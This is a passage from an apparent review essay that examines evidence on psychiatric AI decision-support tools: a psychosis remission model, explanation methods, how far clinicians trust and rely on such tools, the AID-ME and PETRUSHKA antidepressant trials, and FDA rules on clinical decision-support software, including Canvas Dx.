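The psychiatrists lost no accuracy by ignoring the model's predictions about symptoms. The model predicted remission for 52 of the 66 patients, but only 24 of those 52 reached it, and across all 66 its predictions were right half the time. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for remission, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The psychiatrists and the model both scored 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by predicting a 50 percent chance of remission for every patient.

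The advice still made the psychiatrists more optimistic about recovery, but no more accurate. Before seeing it, they correctly identified 65 percent of the patients who would recover and 44 percent of those who wouldn't. Afterwards, they identified 71 and 38 percent, closer to the model's 83 and 24 percent.

The model's calculation barely separated the patients who recovered from the others, and no explanation of why it predicted remission could have fixed that. A faithful explanation would only have described the same weak calculation, and one that merely sounded plausible might have done harm by persuading psychiatrists to follow the model more often.

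The study used the model before treatment, when its predictions were weaker. Van Opstal and colleagues had found that the model predicted week-ten outcomes with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.64 from information collected before treatment, and 0.72 to 0.74 when assessments from weeks one, four and six were added. A second opinion at week six might be more useful, although by then the psychiatrist would also have watched the patient for six weeks.

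van Dee and colleagues see promise in the patients whom psychiatrists found hard, defined as those whom at most three of the eight predicted correctly. The model did better than the psychiatrists on these patients, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06). But this comparison favors the model, because the researchers picked the patients on whom the psychiatrists had done badly. By definition, the psychiatrists were right at most 37.5 percent of the time on these cases, and tossing a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. The researchers also found nothing in the patients' characteristics that would let a psychiatrist recognize a hard case in advance.

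### What an explanation of this model would look like

The same group had already built an explanation method for this kind of network. *Revealing the impact of psychiatric comorbidities on treatment outcome in early psychosis* (van Dee, Kia and colleagues, 2023) describes software that takes a patient's answers to 48 yes-or-no items about other psychiatric problems, switches one answer at a time, and reruns the model. An item's effect is the predicted chance of remission with "yes" minus the chance with "no". Because the method measures how the model responds, the result is faithful to the model for that one change.

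Current depression lowered the predicted chance of remission, as most psychiatrists would expect. But being suicidal in the past month raised it, typically by about five percentage points, and so did substance abuse in the past year. Only about 13 of the 66 patients had been suicidal, so the suicidality result may be due to chance. It could also reflect a real effect, such as closer care for patients in crisis.

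A psychiatrist who read "recently suicidal: better outlook" would probably distrust the prediction, and she might be right to, but she would have learned little about whether it was correct. Removing all 48 items barely changed the model's AUC (from 0.67 to 0.66), so a strange-looking reason is weak evidence of how well the model ranks patients overall.

### Averaging instead of explaining

Since psychiatrists couldn't tell when to rely on the model, van Dee and colleagues suggest always averaging the psychiatrist's prediction with the model's. If the psychiatrist puts the chance of functional remission at 60 percent and the model puts it at 20 percent, the combined estimate is 40 percent. With this method, no one has to understand the model or judge whether it is right about a particular patient.

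Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose the psychiatrist's and the model's estimates are each typically off by σ percentage points, with no overall lean toward optimism or pessimism, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The average is then typically off by

σ × √((1 + ρ)/2).

If σ is 20 and the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the typical error falls to about 14 points. If the two tend to make the same mistakes (ρ = 0.8), it falls only to 19.

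A model can be useful without being better than the clinician, as long as it makes different mistakes. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* reports that adding a less accurate program's predictions to one person's can help more than adding a second person's. In general medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that combining physicians' and LLMs' diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone. Psychiatric researchers have also used formulas to combine clinicians' and models' predictions, as with the suicide-risk scores at Vanderbilt. In *Multimodal Machine Learning Workflows for Prediction of Psychosis*, a study of 334 patients at risk, clinicians missed 38.5 percent of those who later developed psychosis. A sequence of models that added clinical and biological data to the clinicians' estimates missed 15.4 percent.

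In the remission study, averaging the psychiatrists' predictions with the model's would have given an accuracy of 0.54 for symptoms and 0.79 for functioning. The accuracy for symptoms is two points higher than the psychiatrists' own, but lower than predicting "no remission" for every patient would have achieved. The accuracy for functioning is no better than the model's alone. Averaging can't remove an error that both share, and here both predicted too many recoveries. Both also worked from the same file, which included a prognosis recorded at the start of the trial.

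The two opinions also have to be formed separately, because averaging a clinician's view with a model's repetition of it adds little. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial in general medicine, compared an AI system that gave its diagnoses first with one that gave them after the clinician's. In a sample of 29 cases of each kind, the system's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3 percent of cases when it went first and in 48 percent when it went second. The psychosis model didn't have this problem, because it never saw the participants' predictions.

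A psychiatrist who averages her estimate with the model's has no reason to ask how the model reached it, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure. If a clerk's mistake lowers the model's estimate from 60 to 10 percent, for example, the average drops by 25 points and the rule gives her no reason to look for the mistake. She may also know something the model doesn't, since the trial data lacked family history, past trauma and whether patients were likely to take their medication. If her patient has just thrown away his tablets, she shouldn't let a formula move her estimate halfway to the model's. Averaging leaves the checking to auditors, who have to confirm on many patients that the model deserves half the weight. Van Dee and colleagues calculated the averages after the study was over, so nobody has yet tested how psychiatrists would behave under such a rule.

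### The same advice under two labels

Psychiatrists may discount a model's advice just because it comes from a model, as the Canadian experiment with 83 psychiatrists and residents suggested. Participants read notes from four visits by an invented patient, Jane Smith, who had depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The text was identical for everyone, but half the participants, chosen at random, believed that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, while the rest believed that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them.

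The researchers planted errors in half of the material. One recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug Jane was improving on, and one summary left out her side effects. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with the recommendations and how confident they were.

| | Believed it came from AI | Believed it came from a psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 3.13 | 3.61 |
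| Wrong recommendation | 1.75 | 1.86 |

Quality affected the ratings much more than the AI label did. Wrong recommendations scored about 1.5 points lower than right ones, while the AI label lowered the score of a right recommendation by about half a point. The study was too small to establish that the label affected right recommendations more than wrong ones. For the summaries, errors lowered the average rating from 3.60 to 2.95, and the AI label lowered it from 3.48 to 3.07.

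Participants showed a weaker preference for a human source when they rated a summary's accuracy and completeness, which required comparing it with the full note, than when they rated general impressions such as usefulness. People seem to rely on the label when they aren't checking the content.

These psychiatrists noticed the errors, but they only gave ratings, not treatment decisions. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated wrong advice as less helpful but still chose worse drugs after seeing it. The half-point penalty for AI could cause under-reliance but does not measure it.

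### How clinicians say they come to trust a tool

Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the Danish psychologists who tried out a screening model and identified four stages in their accounts of how their trust grew: expecting the tool to be useful, making sense of it, weighing the risks, and deciding when to rely on it. The psychologists would let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not turn anyone away. They also wanted it to read what patients had written in their own words.

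One explanation was useful because it showed several psychologists an answer they had overlooked and could confirm in the patient's record. The patient, who was invented, had a fear of heights but low scores on every questionnaire, and the psychologists were puzzled by his case. The model predicted a specific phobia and listed as the reason that he had answered "yes" when asked whether he had one.

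Other reasons for trusting the model were weaker. "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," one psychologist said, and added that both of them might be wrong. Agreement was especially poor evidence here because the developers had trained the model on the treatments the clinic's own psychologists had chosen. If the training worked, the model would reproduce their choices, including any habitual mistakes.

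Agreement is also uninformative for researchers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that they cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice, because the person would have given that answer anyway. The moments of agreement that built the psychologists' trust therefore could not show whether they relied on the model appropriately.

Explanations can also lower trust. de Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals*, used Boamente, a tool that uses an LLM to look for suicidal thoughts in Portuguese text typed on phones. Professionals who saw explanations of its predictions were more critical of them than those who saw none, who trusted the tool too much. Teaching participants about AI made no significant difference, nor did their profession or knowledge of computing. Being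 more critical helps only if professionals direct their criticism at wrong predictions, since someone who doubts every alert equally may also dismiss a correct one about a patient in danger.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in most studies. In two studies, explanations could either raise or lower trust, and in three they had no effect.

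The preprint *The Clinician in the Loop* comes closer to measuring decisions. It surveyed 33 mental health professionals about AI-generated findings that combine several kinds of data. Findings that clearly pointed to a different diagnosis led them to change their recommendations, while vague findings had little effect. The researchers report that hard-to-interpret findings led to clinical errors. A survey of 33 people is enough to justify a larger experiment, but not to draw firm conclusions.

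Telling clinicians more about a tool may not change their view of it. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, presented 420 US primary care physicians with a fictional tool that advised on prescribing an antidepressant or referring a patient for an ADHD assessment. Physicians who received more information about the tool were no more confident and rated it no more effective. Those with earlier experience of AI said it improved their confidence and the care they gave, but did not report trusting the tool more. Physicians deciding on a prescription reported relying more on their own examination than those deciding on a referral.

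Intensive care clinicians seem to care more about a tool's track record than its explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) showed 14 clinicians alerts for which two explanation methods gave different reasons. Most weren't troubled by the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. However, every alert in the exercise was correct, and clinicians on a ward don't know whether an alert is correct when they receive it.

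People's stated trust in a system can be higher or lower than their measured reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it because it tends to agree with them. Among the experiments in their review that tried to improve reliance, 7 reported a benefit, 5 harm and 6 no clear effect. A psychiatric clinic could collect its own evidence by recording each psychiatrist's estimate before and after they see the model's prediction, along with the patient's condition ten weeks later.

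## Two clinical trials of antidepressant decision tools

Two randomized trials have also measured whether patients do better when their treatment involves an antidepressant decision tool. One tested Aifred, made by a Montreal company, and the other tested PETRUSHKA, from the University of Oxford. In both trials, patients did better with the tool. Neither team set out to test explanations, but both published enough about what clinicians saw for readers to judge whether explanations could have produced the better results.

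### Aifred: a guideline beside a neural network

Aifred's clinician screen has three parts. One shows the questionnaires the patient fills out between visits. Another is an algorithm based on the 2016 Canadian depression guideline. At each visit, the algorithm uses the patient's current treatment, the severity of their depression and how it has changed to show the options and doses the guideline recommends. It is a decision tree, so a psychiatrist could check it step by step, like any rule trace.

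The third part is a neural network that estimates the chance of remission with each of ten treatments, eight single antidepressants and two combinations. Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues trained it on data from 9,042 patients in antidepressant trials, 43 percent of whom had remitted (*Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, 2024). It uses the patient's age, sex, race and 22 ratings of symptoms such as guilt and insomnia. To compare the options, the software runs the same patient's data through the network ten times, changing only the treatment. The network has two hidden layers of 40 units each, or roughly 3,000 weights, which is far fewer than a language model has but still far too many for anyone to follow.

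On 875 patients held back for testing, the AUC was 0.65. If a predicted chance of 50 percent or more counts as a prediction of remission, the network was right for 60 percent of them. Predicting "no remission" for everyone would have been right for 57 percent. When the network did predict remission, it was right about 55 percent of the time. (The paper's table gives 64 percent, but its other figures imply that the table swaps this number with the one for predictions of no remission.)

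The network usually ranked escitalopram first because patients on escitalopram had the highest remission rate in the training data. The developers acknowledge that this preference is a main reason for the benefit they projected. A psychiatrist could presumably get part of that benefit by following a simple rule of starting patients on escitalopram.

### Five features for each drug

The clinician sees the patient's predicted chance of remission with each treatment, the average across all ten treatments, and the 43 percent baseline. A separate report lists the five inputs that mattered most to the prediction, with the patient's answers.

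In the developers' published example, stomach and bowel symptoms come first on the list for escitalopram. Benrimoh and colleagues find this interesting because escitalopram is known to be well tolerated, which would suit a patient with those symptoms. The list for duloxetine has similar symptoms but adds hypochondriasis, which they connect to duloxetine's benefit for physical complaints. These explanations are plausible in the sense used earlier, but the network may have learned something else, for instance that patients with stomach trouble do worse on every drug.

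Each list also explains only one drug's prediction, but the psychiatrist wants to know why escitalopram ranks above duloxetine for this patient. If severe insomnia lowered the chance of remission by ten percentage points whatever the treatment, it would appear near the top of all ten lists but have no bearing on which drug to choose. It would help the psychiatrist more to see which of the patient's answers, if different, would change the ranking.

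The five features come from guided backpropagation, a feature attribution method. Ordinary backpropagation works backward through a network to find how much a small change in each input would change the output. The guided version discards negative signals along the way. The developers preferred it to SHAP because they didn't want to reduce the network's complex relationships to a sum of separate contributions.

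Researchers disagree about whether guided backpropagation is faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. If it hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, guided backpropagation fails this test. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version. Both sides used images, so their results don't show how the method behaves on questionnaire answers. The company could test this by randomizing the weights of its own network and checking whether the same five features come up.

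### The AID-ME trial

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues published the trial of Aifred in 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*. They randomized 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States, instead of randomizing patients, so that no clinician would treat some patients with the tool and others without it. Twenty-five clinicians got the whole tool, and the other 22 got their patients' questionnaire results as PDF files. Both groups received training in the guideline. Neither the patients nor the staff who rated their depression knew which group a patient was in.

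The analysis covered 61 patients. Remission meant scoring below 11 on the MADRS, a 60-point interview scale, at the last rating within about 12 weeks. In the tool group, 12 of 42 patients (29 percent) reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group. Scores fell by an average of 12.0 points with the tool and 4.9 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The trial stopped early because funding ran out after pandemic delays, and with so few patients the result is fragile. Based on earlier studies of similar patients, the researchers would have expected about 10 percent of the control group, or two people, to remit. At that rate, there was a 14 percent chance of seeing no remissions. If two people had remitted, the remission rates would have been 29 percent against 11 percent in the control group, and the difference would not have been significant (P of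 about 0.19).

The groups also differed greatly in size. Clinicians with the tool enrolled 53 patients, and those without it enrolled 21. The researchers suggest that clinicians with the tool may have been keener to recruit, and that this enthusiasm could have affected how they treated patients. Eleven of the 53 dropped out before a second rating, compared with two of the 21. Counting dropouts as not remitted lowers the tool group's remission rate to 23 percent, which is still well above zero.

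Aifred Health helped fund and design the trial. Benrimoh and many of the other authors were employees or shareholders, and Benrimoh personally trained the clinicians in both groups. The authors call for independent researchers to repeat the work with more patients. This matters because an earlier trial of a different algorithm, which used symptoms and tests of how patients process emotion, found no clear benefit. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* reports that, among 913 patients, 55.9 percent responded with the algorithm and 51.8 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

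### What clinicians opened

The Aifred software recorded which parts of the tool clinicians used at each visit.

| Visit | Logged in | Opened the guideline algorithm | Opened the network's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 88% | 69% | 67% |
| 2 (week 2) | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| 3 (weeks 4–6) | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| 4 (week 8) | 71% | 68% | 3% |
| 5 (week 12) | 56% | 47% | 0% |

Clinicians could use the network only to choose a first treatment, so the researchers intended them to open its results at visit 1 or 2 and logged the single later use as an error. The drop in the last column is therefore not evidence that clinicians lost interest.

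The paper labels these figures as shares of clinicians, but only 16 clinicians in the tool group enrolled any patients, and 3 percent of 16 is less than one. The percentages do fit the number of patients at each visit. If they are shares of patients, clinicians opened the network's results at about 32 of 48 first visits and at four later visits, so they never looked at its predictions for at least a quarter of the patients.

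The network's predictions also suggest that it did not produce most of the benefit. In the test data, a typical patient's predicted chance of remission differed by 10.8 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten treatments. Even if every control patient had received the worst treatment and every patient in the tool group the best, this would explain only about 11 points of the 29-point difference between the groups.

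The guideline algorithm is a more likely explanation. Clinicians opened it at most visits through week 8, and it could have prompted them to raise a dose or change a drug that wasn't working. Clinicians in the control group had the same guideline and questionnaire scores, but had to apply the guideline to the scores themselves. Chance and the enthusiasm of the tool group could explain the rest of the difference. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which part of the tool was responsible.

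It is even harder to credit the five-feature report. The published figures give how often clinicians opened the network's results, but not whether they read the reasons or ever changed a prescription because of them.

The reasons, which were a list of symptoms, would also have done little to reveal a problem with the probabilities. The screen showed 43 percent as the usual remission rate, but only 12 of the 61 trial patients (20 percent) remitted. These patients came from psychiatric clinics, and most had recurrent depression and other disorders. If the network's predictions for them were near 43 percent, they were much too optimistic. A psychiatrist who knew her own clinic's remission rate might have noticed this.

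### PETRUSHKA: predictions and preferences

Patients say which side effects they most want to avoid, and PETRUSHKA uses their answers to rank the drugs. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues describe the calculation in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (2025).

The developers first used the records of 187,757 English primary care patients taking fluoxetine to predict how depressed a given patient would be after eight weeks on that drug. This step blends a regression with a neural network, and its predictions were off by 4.56 points on average. Then they used data from 130 trials, with about 40,000 participants, to estimate how much better or worse the same patient would do on each of the other drugs. Adding the two gives a prediction for every drug:

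predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + (effect of X relative to fluoxetine).

Similar models predict the chance that the patient will stop taking each drug and the chance of each of 30 side effects. The software converts everything to a common scale and combines it into one value between 0 and 1:

value = ⅓ × efficacy + ⅓ × acceptability + ⅓ × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …).

Acceptability reflects how likely the patient is to stay on the drug. Each *s* is how well the drug avoids one side effect, and each *w* is how much the patient minds that side effect. The weights *w* add up to 1.

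Suppose the 34-year-old whose sertraline didn't help is choosing between two drugs, with these invented values:

| | Mirtazapine | Escitalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Acceptability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Avoids weight gain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Avoids sexual problems | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Value if she minds only weight gain** | **0.47** | **0.70** |
| **Value if she minds only sexual problems** | **0.70** | **0.53** |

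Her answer reverses the ranking. This last step is interpretable, but the predictions that go into it are not, because some come from a neural network.

The psychiatrist and the patient log in on separate devices during the appointment. Before the tool ranks the drugs, the psychiatrist can exclude any that don't suit the patient's history or other medicines. The patient chooses whether to answer the questions about side effects, and which side effects to name. The screen then shows the top three drugs, each with up to five dots for the overall strength of the recommendation and the predicted chance of the side effects the patient named. The psychiatrist can also look up all 30 drugs. A drug's name appears only after they select it.

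Both of them can therefore follow how her preferences affect the comparison, but little else. The dots combine efficacy, acceptability and side effects, so they don't show whether a drug ranks first because it is likely to work or because people tend to stay on it. The patient's answers only set how much each side effect counts within the third of the value that covers side effects. She can't give efficacy more weight, even if she is so depressed that she would put up with almost any side effect to recover.

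Hiding the drugs' names may stop people from choosing one by reputation. But if the psychiatrist has forgotten to exclude a drug that is dangerous for this patient, she can't tell from the dots and bars. She can notice the mistake only when the name appears, after she and the patient have chosen the drug.

### The PETRUSHKA trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues, JAMA, March 2026) reports a trial that randomized 540 patients at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. Half chose an antidepressant with the tool and half had usual care. The main outcome was whether the patient had stopped the prescribed drug for any reason by week 8.

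Among the 493 patients in the main analysis, 41 of 241 (17 percent) had stopped their antidepressant with the tool, compared with 69 of 252 (27 percent) without it. This is about one fewer patient stopping for every ten who used the tool. Side effects led 9 percent of patients to stop with the tool and 16 percent without it. This evidence is much firmer than AID-ME's, because the trial was eight times as large and the result doesn't depend on one or two patients.

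The evidence that patients felt better is weaker. Depression scores on the PHQ-9, a 27-point questionnaire, didn't differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks they averaged 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 without it, but those figures come from only 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomized. If patients who did badly with the tool were less likely to return the questionnaire, the tool would look better than it was. Patients also knew whether they had used the tool. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who didn't know which patients had used it found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks.

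Knowing about the tool could also have affected the main outcome, since a patient who helps choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it. Another weakness probably made the tool look less effective. HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* notes that the researchers randomized individual patients, not clinicians. A doctor who had learned from the tool could have used that knowledge with patients in usual care, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

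The trial offers very little evidence about psychiatrists' patients, because it included only 33 of them. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that in primary care, 36 of 226 patients stopped with the tool and 66 of 234 stopped without it. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 5 of 15 and 3 of 18 for patients treated by psychiatrists. More of these patients stopped with the tool, but the difference could easily be chance. Cipriani's team suggests that psychiatrists already know a wider range of drugs and can match them to patients better. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist at Kaiser Permanente Washington, adds in an editorial that patients who see a specialist may be more determined to continue treatment. Both explanations are reasonable, but the sample is too small to test them.

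### Better drugs or a better conversation?

The tool changed what doctors prescribed. With it, 81 percent of patients received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 76 percent of patients in usual care received sertraline, citalopram or fluoxetine. These doctors evidently accepted advice more often than the clinicians in the vignette experiment, who rejected most of the good advice they got.

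As with Aifred's preference for escitalopram, such a large shift toward three drugs makes it unclear how much of the benefit came from predictions for individual patients. A leaflet advising family doctors to consider those three drugs before sertraline might have achieved some of it, but the trial had no group that could test this.

Simon's editorial, titled "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers", gives much of the credit to asking patients what they want. Research on matching drugs to patients through genes, brain scans or types of depression has produced decades of disappointment, Simon writes, while asking about preferences adds little cost or delay. Cipriani is more cautious about the cause. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani says that the trial can't separate better matching from the effect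 of deciding together, and that a factorial trial would be needed. Such a trial would have four groups:

| | Patient not asked about side effects | Patient asked about side effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor chooses unaided** | Usual care | Conversation only |
| **Tool ranks the drugs** | Prediction only | PETRUSHKA |

The 2026 trial compared the full PETRUSHKA tool only with usual care and had no "conversation only" group. If patients in such a group stayed on their drugs as often as those who used PETRUSHKA, the prediction models would be adding nothing. Cipriani told HCPLive that the team is designing a double-blind study to find out which part of the intervention produces the effect.

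Even so, Cipriani thinks family doctors and other non-psychiatrists already do better with the tool than with their own judgment. In a second interview, HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), he warns against trusting any such tool automatically, because a model may not work for people unlike those whose data was used to build it.

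### A trial of the explanation itself

London argued that testing a black box against standard care is more important than explaining it. PETRUSHKA has now been tested this way, and a family doctor could reasonably use it based on the result without understanding its neural network. But comparing a whole tool with usual care can't show whether clinicians followed its reasoning. The same advantage over usual care could arise because clinicians read the reasons and rejected bad suggestions, or because they accepted every suggestion and most were good.

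To separate these, researchers could give one group of clinicians the complete Aifred tool and another the same tool without the five-feature report. The rankings, probabilities and guideline algorithm would be identical, so any difference beyond chance would come from the explanation. They should randomize clinicians rather than patients, as AID-ME did, because a clinician who has learned from the reports which symptoms the network relies on can't forget it when treating the next patient.

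The software would record the drug each clinician had in mind before seeing the advice, whether they opened the report, and what they finally prescribed. Pharmacists who didn't know the clinician's group would then check each top-ranked drug against the patient's full record and mark it as suitable or unsuitable. A useful explanation should lead clinicians to reject more unsuitable drugs without rejecting more suitable ones.

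Such a trial would have to be large. If 30 percent of patients remit with the tool alone and 35 percent remit when it also gives an explanation, researchers would need about 1,400 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need still more to allow for similar results among patients of the same clinician. Catching errors is a more direct outcome, but studying it would also take a large trial. If the explanation raised the rejection of unsuitable drugs from 50 to 65 percent, the trial would need about 170 unsuitable recommendations per group, which would require about 1,700 patients per group if one recommendation in ten is unsuitable.

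Researchers could get more errors to study by asking the same clinicians to work through some invented cases with planted errors, since they can't plant dangerous advice in the care of real patients. Each clinician would use the version of the tool they have in the clinic. The invented cases would also allow a third version, in which the report lists five features picked at random. If clinicians caught no more errors with the real features than with the random ones, the content of the explanation would not be helping them catch errors.

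## Laws that ask whether the clinician can review the basis of advice

Under US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, oversees the software depends partly on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to check its advice for themselves. The law doesn't require the developer to run a trial like the one described above.

### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

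The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail. The developer must intend the software to:

1. work without medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors;
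2. display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software for diagnosis or treatment that fails even one of the four criteria is a device. The FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective, though the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

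FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a slightly corrected version on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers how FDA reads the law. For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs and how to obtain them, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details and gaps, such as a missing input. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician wouldn't have time to review the basis of its advice.

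None of this requires an interpretable model. FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a developer might describe, along with expert panels and statistical modeling. But it also wants clinicians to understand what a particular recommendation was based on. In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition partly because the clinician can't see which variables mattered most.

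Another of FDA's examples closely resembles PETRUSHKA and Aifred. The program ranks depression treatments by matching the patient's diagnosis and demographics to a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs, and the psychiatrist has time to consider the ranking. FDA still classifies it as a device because the psychiatrist can't open the full study reports, and the program doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or considerations such as the drugs' warnings. FDA doesn't classify a similar program for cancer drugs as a device because it provides all of this information.

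The warnings could help a psychiatrist reject an unsuitable drug. The study reports are less likely to help during an appointment, because hardly anyone will read them then.

FDA's 2026 revision made the test easier to pass. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), developers now need only summarize their general approach in enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the advice. FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size.

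### Three psychiatric tools under the test

The table applies the guidance to a written depression rule like the bus driver's, a score for the risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days, and an LLM product that suggests psychiatric diagnoses and gives reasons. FDA could disagree with any of the table's answers.

| Condition | Depression rule | Suicide-risk score | LLM with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
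| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met | Met if it reads only text |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Probably met | Uncertain |
| 3. Recommendation to a professional | Probably met | Uncertain | Met if it lists options |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met if documented | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The depression rule has the easiest case because its rule trace shows how the patient's symptoms match published criteria, which is the kind of explanation FDA describes. It could still fail the third condition, because FDA doesn't count a single "specific" diagnosis as a recommendation. FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But a program that prints only "major depressive disorder" when bipolar disorder is still possible may not qualify, so the developer would be safer listing both.

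Some of FDA's examples suggest it would regulate the suicide-risk score, and others suggest it wouldn't. The agency doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts them for the next 24 hours. It also doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. But it treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure as time-critical, and it regulates alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis. A 90-day suicide score that a psychiatrist reads before an appointment looks more like the first two programs. Vanderbilt's alert, which interrupted clinicians during visits, is harder to classify.

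A developer could publish the variables and accuracy figures behind the score and show each patient's main risk factors. The psychiatrist could then check the inputs and the validation study, but not the score itself. The guidance doesn't settle whether that counts as reviewing the score's basis.

Of the three, the LLM is the hardest to reconcile with FDA's expectation that the information behind a recommendation come from well-understood and accepted sources. A model trained on a vast mixture of text may not meet that expectation. A product that retrieves passages from the diagnostic manual and links to them is more likely to meet it.

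Whether an LLM passes may depend on what "basis" means. If it means the evidence for a diagnosis, an LLM that ties each reason to a line in the notes and a criterion in the manual might pass. Written reasons can't be relied on if "basis" means whatever led the model to the diagnosis, since they may leave out something that influenced the answer. FDA's wording gives some support to both readings. FDA asks for sources that the clinician can understand, and adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps.

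A psychiatrist can also paste notes into a general chatbot. FDA's rules depend on what the developer intends a product for, so they may not cover a chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for diagnosis, even if psychiatrists regularly use it for that.

The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use the technology and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports sorting devices this way but wants the FDA to refine the method. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative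 AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

### Canvas Dx and the option of giving no answer

A developer whose software is a device can still sell it by showing FDA that it works. Cognoa did this with Canvas Dx, which helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months. A parent answers questions and uploads two short home videos, and the clinician fills in another questionnaire. A machine-learning model made up of many decision trees combines these answers and videos and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

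FDA authorized Canvas Dx in June 2021 under the name Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, a copy of the device's record, says that more than 65 percent of positive results and more than 85 percent of negative results had to be correct. In a study of 425 children with suspected developmental delay, 81 percent of positive results and 98 percent of negative results agreed with the diagnosis of two or more specialists. Clinicians who use Canvas Dx don't have to be able to follow the model, but they do have to treat it as an aid, because FDA requires a statement that it is not a stand-alone diagnostic (Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*).

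These percentages cover only the children who got a definite answer. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Digital Health Technologies*, an insurer's review, points out that 290 of the 425 results (68 percent) were indeterminate. About 29 percent of the children had autism, so the published figures imply roughly these counts:

| Result | Autism | No autism |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
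| Negative | 1 | 56 |
| Indeterminate | 59 | 231 |

The tool's sensitivity was 98 percent among children with a definite result, but it identified only about half of the children with autism. The rest had to wait for another assessment, as they would have without the tool.

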